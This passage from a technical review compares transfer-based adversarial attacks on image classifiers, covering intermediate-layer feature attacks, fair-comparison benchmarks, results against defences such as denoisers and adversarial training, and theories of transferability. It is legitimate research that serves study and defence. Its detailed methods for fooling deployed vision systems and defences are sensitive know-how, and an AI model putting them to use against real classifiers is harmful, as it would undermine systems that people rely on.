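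With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the target, the targeted success rate was 2.9% for the momentum attack, 12.6% for the class term alone and 24.3% for the class and distance terms together. The distance term nearly doubled the rate even though its weight η was one millionth. A likely reason is that the auxiliary classifier soon assigns the chosen class a probability close to 1, so the class term's gradient nearly vanishes. The attack rescales every gradient to a common size, so even a tiny distance term could then set the direction.

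The method needs one auxiliary classifier for every class and layer, and the researchers trained theirs on ImageNet's training set, which the target models had also been trained on. Its success also depends on the surrogate. In a test with ten classes, the targeted success rate averaged 34% with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and 2.3% with VGG-19. The best layer was the same for every target. In DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, it was at or near the end of the third of four stages, roughly where ILA had worked best in ResNet-18.

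### Several layers and the output together

Features typical of a class in one middle layer do not guarantee that label, even in the surrogate. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability*, therefore attacked several layers at once and brought back the ordinary classification loss J:

$$\max_{x'} \; \sum_l \lambda_l \left[ p_{l,c}(x') + \eta \, \frac{\left\lVert F_l(x') - F_l(x) \right\rVert_2}{\left\lVert F_l(x) \right\rVert_2} \right] - \gamma \, J(x', c)$$

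The weights λ_l are equal and sum to one. Subtracting J pushes the surrogate's final answer towards c. The table gives targeted success rates in per cent, each averaged over 75,000 attempts. The arrows point from surrogate to target.

| Attack | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 → MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
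| One layer | 19.4 | 13.6 | 20.4 | 10.7 |
| One layer and output | 40.3 | 24.9 | 37.4 | 16.9 |
| Five layers | 38.6 | 31.0 | 44.4 | 22.4 |
| Five layers and output | 57.9 | 43.5 | 50.1 | 24.4 |

Adding the output loss to the single-layer attack raised targeted success in every column, by 6 to 21 points. The output therefore holds information about the chosen class that a middle layer lacks, and the best attack in the table combines intermediate-layer and output losses. When the attacker only wants the model to make an error, adding the output loss slightly reduces success. In the five-layer attack from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, it lowered the error rate from 94.2% to 90.9%.

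The researchers chose the layers by running trial attacks between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 on separate images, and reused those layers for all other targets. VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 played no part in that choice, so their columns are a cleaner test, and the gains persist there. The output-level attacks are a weak baseline because they used no random image transformations and at most ten steps. The single-layer rows may also understate the single-layer attack, which reached 30.9% from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 in the earlier paper, where it used larger auxiliary classifiers.

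The same study also tested the attack when the surrogate and target were trained on different images. The researchers built two sets of 15 broad classes, such as "bird" and "boat", that shared ten class names but no images. With a ResNet-50 trained on one set and a DenseNet-121 trained on the other, the five-layer attack with the output loss had a targeted success rate of 63.1%, compared with 11.7% for the momentum attack. These rates are not comparable with those for 1,000 classes, because with only 15 classes a random misclassification matches the chosen class fairly often.

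Transfer was much harder from a 15-class surrogate to a target with all 1,000 classes, where the same two attacks succeeded 12.6% and 0.9% of the time. When the surrogate had 1,000 classes and the target had 15, adding the output loss lowered the five-layer attack's success rate from 45.5% to 36.3%. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest, probably correctly, that the two models divide pictures into classes so differently that the surrogate's boundaries no longer help.

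### Where the change appears, layer by layer

The auxiliary classifiers also offered a way to look inside the target model. The researchers trained a set on each network, which allowed them to compare surrogate and target at every depth. They defined the disruption at layer l as the rise in the estimated probability of the chosen class:

$$\text{disruption}_l = p_{l,c}(x') - p_{l,c}(x)$$

If an attack raises the probability that a layer's features match the chosen class from 0.02 to 0.80, the disruption at that layer is 0.78. The measurement uses the finished image, so it does not affect how the target model processes that image.

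In the multi-layer study, Inkawhich and colleagues measured disruption over 5,000 adversarial images per attack, in both directions between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. The momentum attack produced high disruption only in the last few layers of the surrogate, and very little in the surrogate's early layers or anywhere in the target. The single-layer feature attack strongly disrupted the middle layers of both networks, though more in the surrogate, but its effect fell sharply in the last few layers. The middle features looked almost certainly like the chosen class, yet the later layers did not turn them into that label. Adding the output loss raised disruption in the final layers of both networks, and adding more intermediate layers raised it near the depths of those layers.

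The earlier single-layer study had found a similar pattern. Attacks on very early layers disrupted those layers most and lost their class-specific effect in later layers, though they still caused many errors. Attacks on the best layers had a strong effect throughout the network. Disruption in the target peaked at around 80% when the surrogate was DenseNet-121 or ResNet-50, but at around 40% when it was VGG-19, which fits VGG-19's poor results as a surrogate.

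These profiles support the idea that output-level noise exploits features peculiar to the surrogate's last layers. However, disruption measures only movement towards the chosen class. The momentum attack from ResNet-50 made DenseNet-121 mislabel 44.7% of the images but reached the chosen class in only 3.0%, so it must have changed the target model's features considerably, though not in the intended direction. The measure also favours the feature attacks to some extent, since they maximise this same probability in the surrogate. That advantage is less direct in the target model, because the attacks never used its auxiliary classifiers.

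To find out why some layers transfer better, Inkawhich and colleagues compared the auxiliary classifiers' predictions with the surrogate's final predictions. Agreement was low in early layers and began to rise sharply just after the layer that transferred best. They infer that features up to that layer mostly describe the images, while later features increasingly reflect how the particular network assigns labels. The evidence is a correlation in three convolutional networks, so it makes the explanation plausible but does not establish it.

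### Averaging gradients over masked copies

An attacker who only wants a wrong label does not need a model of another class, but must still choose which features to disturb. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* that NRDM's plain distance wastes effort on features that only the surrogate uses. The gradient of the correct class's score with respect to a feature indicates how much that feature supports the label, but a single gradient is noisy and often large away from the object.

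Their Feature Importance-aware Attack, FIA, averages gradients over many damaged copies of the clean image. Let s be the surrogate's score for the correct class before it converts scores to probabilities. The weights are

$$w = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial s(x \odot M_n)}{\partial F_l(x \odot M_n)}$$

Each mask M_n blanks out pixels at random, and the symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel. C scales the result to length one. Wang, Guo and colleagues used 30 copies and blanked each pixel with a probability of 30% when attacking ordinary classifiers. Random masking leaves the object's overall shape intact, so gradients tied to the object should agree from copy to copy while the others cancel out. The attacker computes the weights once and then minimises

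$$\sum_j w_j \, F_l(x')_j$$

This lowers features with positive weights and raises those with negative weights.

Suppose a layer has three features for a photograph of a dog. The first responds to the muzzle, the second to a texture that only the surrogate uses, and the third counts against the label "dog". At the clean image, the gradients are (0.1, 0.9, −0.4). On three masked copies they are (0.7, 0.9, −0.5), (0.5, −0.8, −0.3) and (0.6, −0.1, −0.4). The sum over the masked copies is (1.8, 0, −1.2), because the second entries cancel. Scaled to length one, the weights are about (0.83, 0, −0.55).

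Suppose one possible adversarial image, A, changes the features by (−1, −3, 0) and another, B, changes them by (−2, 0, 1). A plain distance objective selects A, because its change has length 3.2 compared with 2.2 for B. The clean image's gradient also ranks A first, with a score of −2.8 compared with −0.6, where lower is better. Under FIA's weights, A scores about −0.8 and B about −2.2, so the attack selects B. B suppresses the muzzle and strengthens the evidence against a dog, whereas most of A's change is to the texture feature specific to the surrogate.

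Wang, Guo and colleagues tested this reasoning by running the attack with no weights, with weights from the clean image's gradient, and with weights from the averaged gradient. The averaged version transferred best in every case. This is better evidence for the averaging than a comparison with other attacks, because only the weights differ.

### Following the image from black to full brightness

A gradient can also mislead by being too small. If a feature already supports the label so strongly that the score has levelled off, a small change in the feature barely alters the score, even though removing the feature would. This is called saturation. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, deal with it by adding up a feature's contribution as the picture brightens from black to its normal state. For feature j, the attribution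 is

$$A_j = \sum_i x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial F_j}(\alpha x) \, \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x) \, d\alpha$$

Here α is the brightness, x_i is a pixel value and s is the surrogate's output for the correct class. The two derivatives measure how a pixel affects the feature and how the feature affects the output. The attributions of all the features in a layer add up to the total rise in the output from the black picture to the full-brightness one.

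The exact calculation would need a separate gradient for every feature, close to a million at each brightness. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that the two derivatives vary independently along the path, which leads to a much cheaper approximation:

$$A_j \approx \left( F_j(x) - F_j(0) \right) \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial s}{\partial F_j}\left( \tfrac{m}{n} x \right)$$

F_j(0) is the feature's value for the black picture. The average on the right needs only one gradient calculation at each of n brightness levels, and the researchers used 30. Their Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) replaces x with the adversarial image x′ in the first bracket and minimises the total attribution.

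In the dog example, let the features be (4, 3, 1) for the clean image and (0, 1, 0) for a black one. Suppose the gradients are (0.9, −0.6, −0.2) at one third of full brightness, (0.5, 0, −0.3) at two thirds and (0.1, 0.9, −0.4) at full brightness. Their average is (0.5, 0.1, −0.3), which gives attributions of 2.0, 0.2 and −0.3. The muzzle now has the largest attribution, although its gradient at full brightness is only 0.1. Under these averaged weights, image A scores −0.8 and image B scores −1.3, so NAA also selects B.

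NAA is more similar to FIA than its derivation suggests. The black picture's features are constant, so they do not affect the search, which leaves a weighted sum of features, as in FIA. The main difference is that NAA computes the weights from dimmed copies instead of masked ones. Zhang and colleagues also tried weighting positive and negative attributions differently, and using curved functions to emphasise large or small attributions. Treating all attributions equally worked best, which suggests that strengthening evidence against the correct label matters as much as suppressing evidence for it.

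### How much the weighting gained

Zhang and colleagues compared both weighted attacks with three older ones on 1,000 images, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate. They then repeated the test with every attack modified to include random resizing and a step that spreads the noise over patches. The figures are the percentages of adversarial images that each target model mislabelled.

| Attack | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception-v4, with additions | ResNet-152, with additions |
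|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 41.1 | 32.7 | 70.0 | 53.6 |
| NRDM | 61.3 | 50.8 | 66.7 | 59.5 |
| Feature Disruptive Attack | 42.9 | 35.4 | 50.4 | 39.2 |
| FIA | 83.2 | 71.6 | 87.2 | 80.1 |
| NAA | 85.0 | 77.1 | 89.4 | 83.6 |

With the additions, FIA's lead over the momentum attack on Inception-v4 fell from 42 points to 17, and NRDM went from 20 points ahead to 3 behind. In this test, choosing which features to change therefore still gave an advantage over a stronger output-level attack, while simply enlarging the change did not. NAA improved on FIA by only 2 to 6 points.

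FIA's own paper shows that its advantage depends on the surrogate. When Wang, Guo and colleagues made the images on Inception-ResNet-v2, FIA fooled Inception-v4 77.5% of the time, while an output-level attack with random resizing and patch-wise noise fooled it 78.0% of the time. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target, FIA succeeded 95.7% of the time and the same output-level attack 89.1%.

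The older feature attacks may have been at a disadvantage in these comparisons because Wang, Guo and colleagues ran every feature attack on the layer they had chosen for FIA. They had chosen it partly by checking which middle layers gave good results. From VGG-16 to Inception-v3, NRDM succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 80.3% for the momentum attack. Naseer and colleagues had earlier found that NRDM did better than the momentum attack when they ran NRDM for 100 steps.

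NAA's largest gains were against classifiers trained on adversarial images. Against one such Inception-v3, Zhang and colleagues report success rates of 50.5% for NAA and 36.1% for FIA. FIA's inventors had measured 43.9% against the same kind of model, after reducing the share of blanked pixels to 10% for attacks on such models. The two papers used different test images, so the masking may not explain the whole difference between the FIA results, but a well-tuned FIA would probably narrow NAA's lead.

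### Later refinements

Several later attacks keep the weighted sum and change how the attacker obtains the weights. The Random Patch Attack (RPA) masks patches of the image instead of single pixels. The black-box feature attack (BFA) is also designed to focus on features that unseen networks share.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)*, argue that existing feature-level attacks take many steps but achieve about as much as a single step in feature space. This is plausible for FIA because its weights stay fixed. In the dog example, all ten pixel steps use the same feature direction, (0.83, 0, −0.55), even after the features have moved and their importance may have changed. P2FA instead repeatedly perturbs the features themselves while constructing the adversarial image.

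Targeted attacks can also use importance weights. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) starts, like ILA, from an image produced by a baseline attack. It averages gradients over masked copies to weight features by their importance to the attacker's chosen class, and does the same for the original class. It then combines the two sets of weights so that further steps move the features towards the chosen class and away from the original one. The method doesn't require training auxiliary classifiers.

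## Benchmarks that rerun the attacks under equal conditions

The researchers who introduced intermediate-layer attacks chose the competing attacks, surrogates and settings for their own tests. Three groups have since rerun many of the attacks with the same images, budget and target models. Compared with a strong output-level attack, intermediate-layer attacks lose most of their advantage, although some still lead with some surrogates and budgets.

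### TA-Bench

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called TA-Bench in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*. They had also invented ILA++, so they had no motive to make it look weak. They used 5,000 ImageNet images that all ten of their models classified correctly. Each model in turn served as the surrogate, with the other nine as targets. Five of the ten models are convolutional networks, four are transformers, and one (MLP-Mixer) is neither.

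Every attack ran for 100 steps with a budget of 8/255, and the researchers tuned its settings for each surrogate on 500 separate images. The score is the targets' accuracy on the adversarial images, averaged over targets and then over surrogates, so a lower score means a stronger attack. Each target resized and cropped the images as it would in normal use. Many earlier tests skipped this step, which makes an attack look slightly stronger. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the targets' accuracy under the plain iterative attack was 86.2% without this step and 87.8% with it.

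Li and colleagues tried each objective with two optimisers. The simple one is the plain iterative gradient-sign attack. The strong one uses a variant of momentum and randomly changes the image before each gradient calculation by adding noise, deleting patches of the perturbation, and resizing, padding and shifting the picture. The table gives the target models' remaining accuracy in per cent, at a perturbation budget of 8/255 except in the last column.

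| Objective | Simple | Strong | Strong, 15 new targets | Strong, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output loss (baseline) | 91.58 | 42.42 | 52.65 | 22.73 |
| TAP | 91.25 | 51.54 | 62.13 | 25.85 |
| ILA++ | 79.85 | 41.50 | 52.96 | 18.54 |
| FIA | 80.07 | 54.14 | 62.92 | 36.55 |
| NAA | 72.65 | 42.60 | 53.48 | 22.93 |

With the simple optimiser, the newer feature-level attacks perform as well as their original papers suggest. NAA beats the baseline by 19 points and ILA++ beats it by 12. The older attacks fall short of their papers' claims. NRDM left 91.58%, the same as the baseline, and the Feature Disruptive Attack left 94.72%, a worse result than the baseline gets without attacking features.

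The strong optimiser removes nearly all of this lead. ILA++ stays 0.9 points ahead of the baseline, while NAA falls 0.2 points behind and FIA 12 points behind. The baseline improved by 49 points, little of which came from momentum, since momentum alone left it at 87.64%. The improvement also took little computation, because the strong optimiser uses only one randomly altered copy of the image per step.

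Li and colleagues found this combination by searching on the same ten models, which could have favoured the baseline, but the result was the same on the 15 new targets. The baseline and ILA both reduced accuracy on those targets to 52.65%, and no other attack in the table reduced it further.

### Why the gap almost closes

TA-Bench measures accuracy and does not examine the networks' internals, so the reason can only be inferred. The most likely explanation is that augmentation and middle-layer objectives both reduce overfitting to the surrogate, so an attacker who already uses one gains less from adding the other. A middle-layer objective does not depend on the surrogate's last layers, while random shifts and resizing rule out perturbations that stop working when the image moves by a few pixels.

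The feature-level objectives mostly failed to improve on the strong baseline, although other methods showed that improvement was possible. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the baseline left the targets with 35.70% accuracy. The Skip Gradient Method, which sends more of the gradient through the network's shortcut connections, lowered this to 31.97%. Another of Li and colleagues' own methods, which attacks many slightly different versions of the surrogate, lowered it to 27.09%.

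FIA's fixed weights may partly explain its 12-point deficit. If augmentation shifts a dog's muzzle, the muzzle may land on positions whose weights came from the background. But NAA also uses fixed weights and had a much smaller deficit, so they can't be the full explanation.

A weak baseline can also hide a method's advantage. Self-ensemble, a method for transformers, attaches the network's own classifier to the output of every block and attacks all the predictions together. It is a borderline intermediate-layer attack because it uses class predictions from the middle layers instead of measuring how far their features move. With DeiT, a transformer, as the surrogate, adding self-ensemble to the simple baseline lowered the remaining accuracy only from 90.28% to 89.18%. Adding it to the strong optimiser lowered accuracy from 36.58% to 18.61%, the best result in the main comparison. This fits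 the earlier finding that ILPD adds a good deal to random resizing. TA-Bench's comparison does not include ILPD, so the near-tie for ILA++ and NAA may not extend to it.

### The surrogate and the budget

Results vary widely between surrogates, which the averages don't show. With the strong optimiser, TAP is 28 points worse than the baseline when the surrogate is ResNet-50 (63.34% against 35.70%) but 6 points better when it is ConvNeXt (27.26% against 33.64%). NAA is slightly worse than the baseline on ResNet-50 and about 5 points better on MLP-Mixer. Researchers who test only on ResNet-50 could therefore reject a method that works well elsewhere, or accept one that works poorly elsewhere.

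Some attacks use several surrogates at once and send the target a few queries. *TransferBench* similarly argues that earlier tests of these attacks were too optimistic because they neglected the choice of surrogates and seldom included robust targets.

The size of the budget also matters. At 16/255, accuracy fell to 17.69% under ILA and 22.73% under the strong baseline. ILA beat the baseline with eight of the ten surrogates, all but ResNet-50, where the two tied, and the transformer Swin. A larger budget may give ILA more room to enlarge the feature change in a direction that already works, but Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

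ILA lost its advantage when tested under an L2 budget, which limits the total size of the perturbation across the picture instead of the largest change to any one pixel value. ILA left accuracy at 59.67%, while the strong baseline lowered it to 55.46%.

### Similar and dissimilar targets

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, compared 23 attacks on 5,000 images, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They criticize earlier researchers for often giving their own method more computation than its rivals. For example, VT, an output-level attack, averages gradients over 20 noisy copies of the image at every step. In attacks from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50, VT succeeded 68.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for DI²-FGSM using a single resized copy. With 20 copies, DI²-FGSM reached 76.5%.

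Zhao and colleagues gave each type of attack as many steps as it needed, which was 50 for the feature-level attacks and DI²-FGSM. DI²-FGSM also used five copies per step. For the feature-level attacks that disturb a single layer, they compared different layers of ResNet-50, and the second of its four main stages always worked best. The last stage worked much worse, as in the original ILA experiments. The figures are the percentages of adversarial images that each target mislabelled at a budget of 16/255.

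| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative | 79.6 | 72.7 | 43.6 | 21.2 |
| Momentum | 85.7 | 78.1 | 55.8 | 31.4 |
| DI²-FGSM | 99.0 | 99.1 | 69.8 | 36.9 |
| ILA | 94.5 | 92.6 | 72.3 | 38.3 |
| FIA | 97.5 | 97.1 | 88.4 | 61.8 |
| NAA | 96.7 | 95.3 | 85.0 | 55.0 |

DI²-FGSM does slightly better on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, where every strong attack nearly always succeeds. FIA and NAA do clearly better on Inception-v3 and ViT, where attacks made on ResNet-50 transfer less easily. This is the best independent evidence that choosing important features helps an attack transfer to an unfamiliar architecture. At the smaller perturbation budget of 8/255, however, FIA's lead over DI²-FGSM on ViT falls from 25 points to 5.5, and on VGG-19 FIA is 9 points behind.

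These results are compatible with TA-Bench's because DI²-FGSM uses only one kind of transformation, whereas TA-Bench's strong optimiser combines several. When Zhao and colleagues added DI²-FGSM or momentum to the other attacks, the order within each category hardly changed. This shows that FIA remains better than TAP, for example, but not that it remains better than an equally augmented output-level attack.

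Perturbations with the same budget can still differ in visibility. On LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference where lower means less visible, DI²-FGSM scored 0.176, almost the same as the plain attack's 0.175. NAA scored 0.207 and FIA 0.225, so some of their extra success came with a more noticeable change. The momentum attack was even more visible, at 0.290, and succeeded less often than NAA or FIA.

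Zhao and colleagues also tried 100 images per attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service with an undisclosed design. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the service's top label. FIA succeeded 74% of the time, NAA 73%, DI²-FGSM 65% and the plain attack 55%. With so few images, the nine-point gap between FIA and DI²-FGSM could easily be due to chance.

### The newest feature-level attacks

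The February 2026 review by Wang and colleagues covers more than 100 attacks, including several that neither of the other groups tested. Untargeted attacks ran for ten steps with a perturbation budget of 16/255, usually with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The feature-level attacks generally built on the momentum attack, without strong augmentation. The review averages success rates over 13 models, of which eight are ordinary classifiers (including ResNet-50 itself) and five are defences.

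The momentum baseline averaged 38.3%, ILA 37.7% and NAA 40.5%. These differences are too small to be meaningful, because the published averages for some feature-level attacks differ by one or two points from the mean of the 13 rates listed beside them. P2FA (69.3%) and BFA (71.6%) scored much higher, which shows that feature-level attacks have improved a great deal since 2022.

They are still not the strongest attacks in the review. The table compares their success rates, in per cent, with those of the best attack in each of three other categories. MEF changes how the attacker computes gradients to find images whose neighbours also fool the surrogate. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate before attacking it. OPS accumulates gradients over many image transformations and random perturbations.

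| Attack | Average of 13 | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 38.3 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 40.6 |
| P2FA | 69.3 | 97.9 | 43.7 | 43.9 |
| BFA | 71.6 | 94.1 | 52.7 | 44.6 |
| MEF | 77.5 | 95.3 | 68.4 | 47.6 |
| DRA | 86.4 | 96.8 | 75.3 | 70.8 |
| OPS | 91.2 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 60.9 |

Including the surrogate, ResNet-50, raises every attack's average, and the weak attacks' averages most. Without it, the momentum attack averages 33.1% and BFA about 69%, so BFA's lead over this baseline is slightly larger than in the published averages.

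Wang and colleagues warn that ranking attacks across categories can mislead, because effectiveness varies widely between categories and an attacker can combine methods from several, for example by using BFA's objective with OPS's transformations. The review does not test such combinations. BFA and P2FA have therefore not yet been tested in the comparison where ILA++ and NAA lost their lead, and their 30-point advantage over the momentum attack does not show an advantage over output-level attacks in general.

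The two ResNet-50 benchmarks also disagree about FIA. It fooled Inception-v3 40.2% of the time in Wang and colleagues' tests and 88.4% of the time in Zhao and colleagues' tests at the same budget. The momentum attack's rates differ too (37.4% and 55.8%), but by much less. FIA ran for ten steps in one benchmark and 50 in the other, and the groups used different images. They may also have used different layers or different trained versions of ResNet-50. Ten steps may be too few for these objectives, since NAA fooled even the surrogate only 84.7% of the time in the 2026 tests. An attack's low rank in a benchmark with fixed settings can therefore be due to the settings as much as to the idea behind the attack.

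### Attacks towards a chosen class

For targeted attacks, Wang and colleagues allowed 300 steps and counted an attack as successful only if a model assigned the image to the attacker's chosen class. They conclude that manipulating intermediate representations consistently beats manipulating the final output, but their figures only partly support this. Clean Feature Mixup, which blends features from other images into the surrogate's own during the attack, had an average success rate of 37.7%, compared with 14.8% for the Logit attack, which raises the chosen class's score at the output.

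FFT, which strengthens the chosen class's features in a middle layer and suppresses the original class's, reached the chosen class only 13.3% of the time on average. Much of that average came from ResNet-50 itself; on the other 12 models, FFT averaged 6.3% and the Logit attack 11.2%. BFA, the best feature-level attack for causing errors of any kind, reached the chosen class 4.3% of the time. L2T, which learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step, had the highest average, 56.6%.

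### Defended targets

In the 2026 review, BFA raises the momentum attack's success rate by 36 percentage points on VGG-16 but by only 4 on the adversarially trained model, from 40.6% to 44.6%. Both rates overstate the attacks' effect because they include images the model would have misclassified anyway. Such images probably make up most of the plain iterative attack's 39.7% success rate on the adversarially trained model, since that attack transfers poorly to ordinary models.

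Zhao and colleagues report the missing comparison for their own adversarially trained model. It mislabelled 22.2% of the clean images, 22.1% after the plain attack and 25.1% after FIA. Adversarial training therefore considerably reduced this model's accuracy on clean images, but FIA raised its error rate only 2.9 percentage points above the clean rate. TA-Bench's three adversarially trained targets were similarly resistant at 8/255, keeping 94.72% accuracy after the strong baseline and 94.27% after NAA.

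Transferred attacks can still fool adversarially trained models. DRA fooled the one in the 2026 review 70.8% of the time. When Zhao and colleagues used an adversarially trained surrogate, the error rate on their defended model rose to 62.0%, although their perturbation budget was twice the one used to train that model. Here, the surrogate's resemblance to the target evidently matters more than using a middle-layer objective.

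Other defences gave much less protection against feature-level attacks. The 2026 review includes the high-level guided denoiser, a network trained to remove adversarial noise from images. The momentum attack got past it 17.9% of the time and BFA 78.0%. DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and removes it with an image generator, held up better against BFA, failing 26.0% of the time compared with 13.3% under the momentum attack. But OPS defeated it 88.9% of the time, so its resistance to BFA is little evidence of resistance to stronger attacks. Failure rates varied less for randomised smoothing, in which a classifier votes over many noisy copies of the image. They were 27.4% under the momentum attack, 33.0% under BFA and 69.4% under OPS.

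Intermediate-layer attacks transfer better only for particular methods under particular conditions. The evidence is strongest for attacks that select important features, when they are compared with a plain or momentum attack and the target differs in design from the surrogate. It is weakest at a perturbation budget of 8/255, where ILA++ and NAA gain almost nothing over an output-level attack with several kinds of augmentation. A study that reports a gain from a middle-layer objective on another kind of model needs to compare it with such an augmented output-level attack before attributing the gain to the layer.

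## Theory of when an attack carries over to another model

The benchmarks measure how often attacks transfer but do not explain why. Researchers have proposed three main explanations. Networks may rely on the same fragile patterns in their training data, attacks that fail to transfer may have overfitted to the surrogate, and networks may be converging on similar internal representations. Gupta and colleagues add that transfer also depends on whether the attacker changes the input or the activations.

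### Shared but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial images exploit patterns that really do help to classify photographs. They use "feature" for any number f(x) that can be computed from an image, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if it still does so after an attacker has applied the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

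$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] > 0$$

Suppose a feature f(x) averages 0.3 for dogs (y = 1) and −0.3 for cats (y = −1), and an invisible perturbation can shift it by 0.5 in either direction. The feature is useful because 𝔼[y · f(x)], the average of y · f(x) over images, is 0.3. It is not robust because an attacker can push that average down to −0.2. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so the network learns this one too.

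To test whether such features are enough for classification, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, every label in the new training set looks wrong. They trained new networks on this set and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels. When they picked the new classes at random, these networks reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9%, compared with 96.6% after normal training.

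In a harder version, they perturbed all images of a given class toward the same wrong class. A network that learned from the visible content of these images would misclassify ordinary photographs, but the trained networks still classified 43.7% of ordinary images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet. The perturbations must therefore carry information about the wrong class that also holds for ordinary images of that class.

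If different networks learn the same fragile features, an attack that exploits them in one network should work on the others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by ResNet-50's adversarial images. This fits the explanation, but the correlation covers only five architectures, and a general resemblance to ResNet-50 could account for both results. Other researchers have built adversarial images that do not transfer, and a new network cannot learn to classify by training on them. Adversarial images therefore have other causes too, though fragile features may be the main cause of those that transfer.

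The relabelling result can hold even though targeted attacks rarely transfer on ImageNet. A likely reason is that a network in training can pick up a faint pattern from many thousands of images, while the same pattern in a single image is too weak to change the label a trained network assigns. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features are entangled with robust ones, and uses this connection to make targeted attacks that transfer well. Features therefore probably don't divide cleanly into fragile and robust.

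This account gives no reason to favour the middle layers. An output-level attack should also find the shared features, so the account does not explain why such attacks so often fail on other networks.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

Output-level attacks are usually thought to transfer poorly because they exploit quirks of the surrogate's last layers. Guo and colleagues describe middle-layer features as "believed to be largely shared" among networks, and their attack, ILA++, replaces all the later layers with a linear function. Support for the idea of shared features comes from experiments that connected the early layers of one convolutional network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones in these experiments. Inkawhich and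 colleagues' layer-by-layer measurements also fit the usual explanation, because the momentum attack disturbed little beyond the surrogate's last layers.

However, ILA++ both removes the surrogate's last layers and makes the objective more linear, which Guo and colleagues think improves transfer by itself. We therefore can't tell from its large gain over the plain iterative attack which change matters more. ILPD also succeeds at many different layers, and random transformations of the image recover most of the same gain while leaving the last layers in place. Both results suggest that there are other causes too. There is therefore good evidence for overfitting, but weaker evidence that it happens mainly in the last layers.

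### Convergence between networks

Huh and colleagues propose that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of the world. They describe a network by how similar it makes each pair of inputs. If f(x) is now the whole list of features for an input, the similarity of two inputs is the dot product

$$K(x_i, x_j) = f(x_i) \cdot f(x_j)$$

Two networks are aligned if they represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. Huh and colleagues usually measured alignment by finding each input's nearest neighbours in both networks and calculating how much the two sets overlap. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more aligned with one another. Vision and language models, compared using pictures and their captions, also became more aligned as they improved, but their alignment score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1.

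Later studies disagree about how much of this convergence is real. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common score that compares the two whole tables, can be well above zero for unrelated networks if each has many features and the comparison uses few samples. They corrected for this by shuffling which picture went with which caption and measuring the score that remained. After the correction, CKA no longer rose systematically with model size, but agreement about nearest neighbours still did. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that models agree on which samples are related, both nearby and across the whole collection, but agree much less on the distances between them.

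The trend between vision and language also depends on the data. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that it weakens greatly when the comparison uses a million samples instead of about a thousand. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that it persists in newer models if the captions are clean and informative, but that models of the same modality remain much more alike than models of different modalities. The comparison within a modality is the relevant one for attacks that transfer between image networks.

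Even strong convergence would not guarantee transfer. These studies compare networks on ordinary inputs, but an adversarial image may move features in directions that hardly vary across ordinary images. The measures also ignore rotation. If a second network's features are the first network's features rotated by Q, then Qf(x_i) · Qf(x_j) = f(x_i) · f(x_j), so every entry in the table of dot products stays the same. Two networks can therefore score as perfectly aligned while using entirely different coordinates.

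### Two networks with the same function

Gupta and colleagues' proof starts from this freedom to change coordinates. Their first network computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of H features and w holds the weights that turn them into an output. The second uses an invertible matrix Q to express the same features differently, and adjusts its weights to compensate:

$$\tilde{\varphi}(x) = Q^{-1}\varphi(x), \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^{\top} w$$

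The matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input:

$$\tilde{w} \cdot \tilde{\varphi}(x) = w^{\top} Q\, Q^{-1} \varphi(x) = w \cdot \varphi(x)$$

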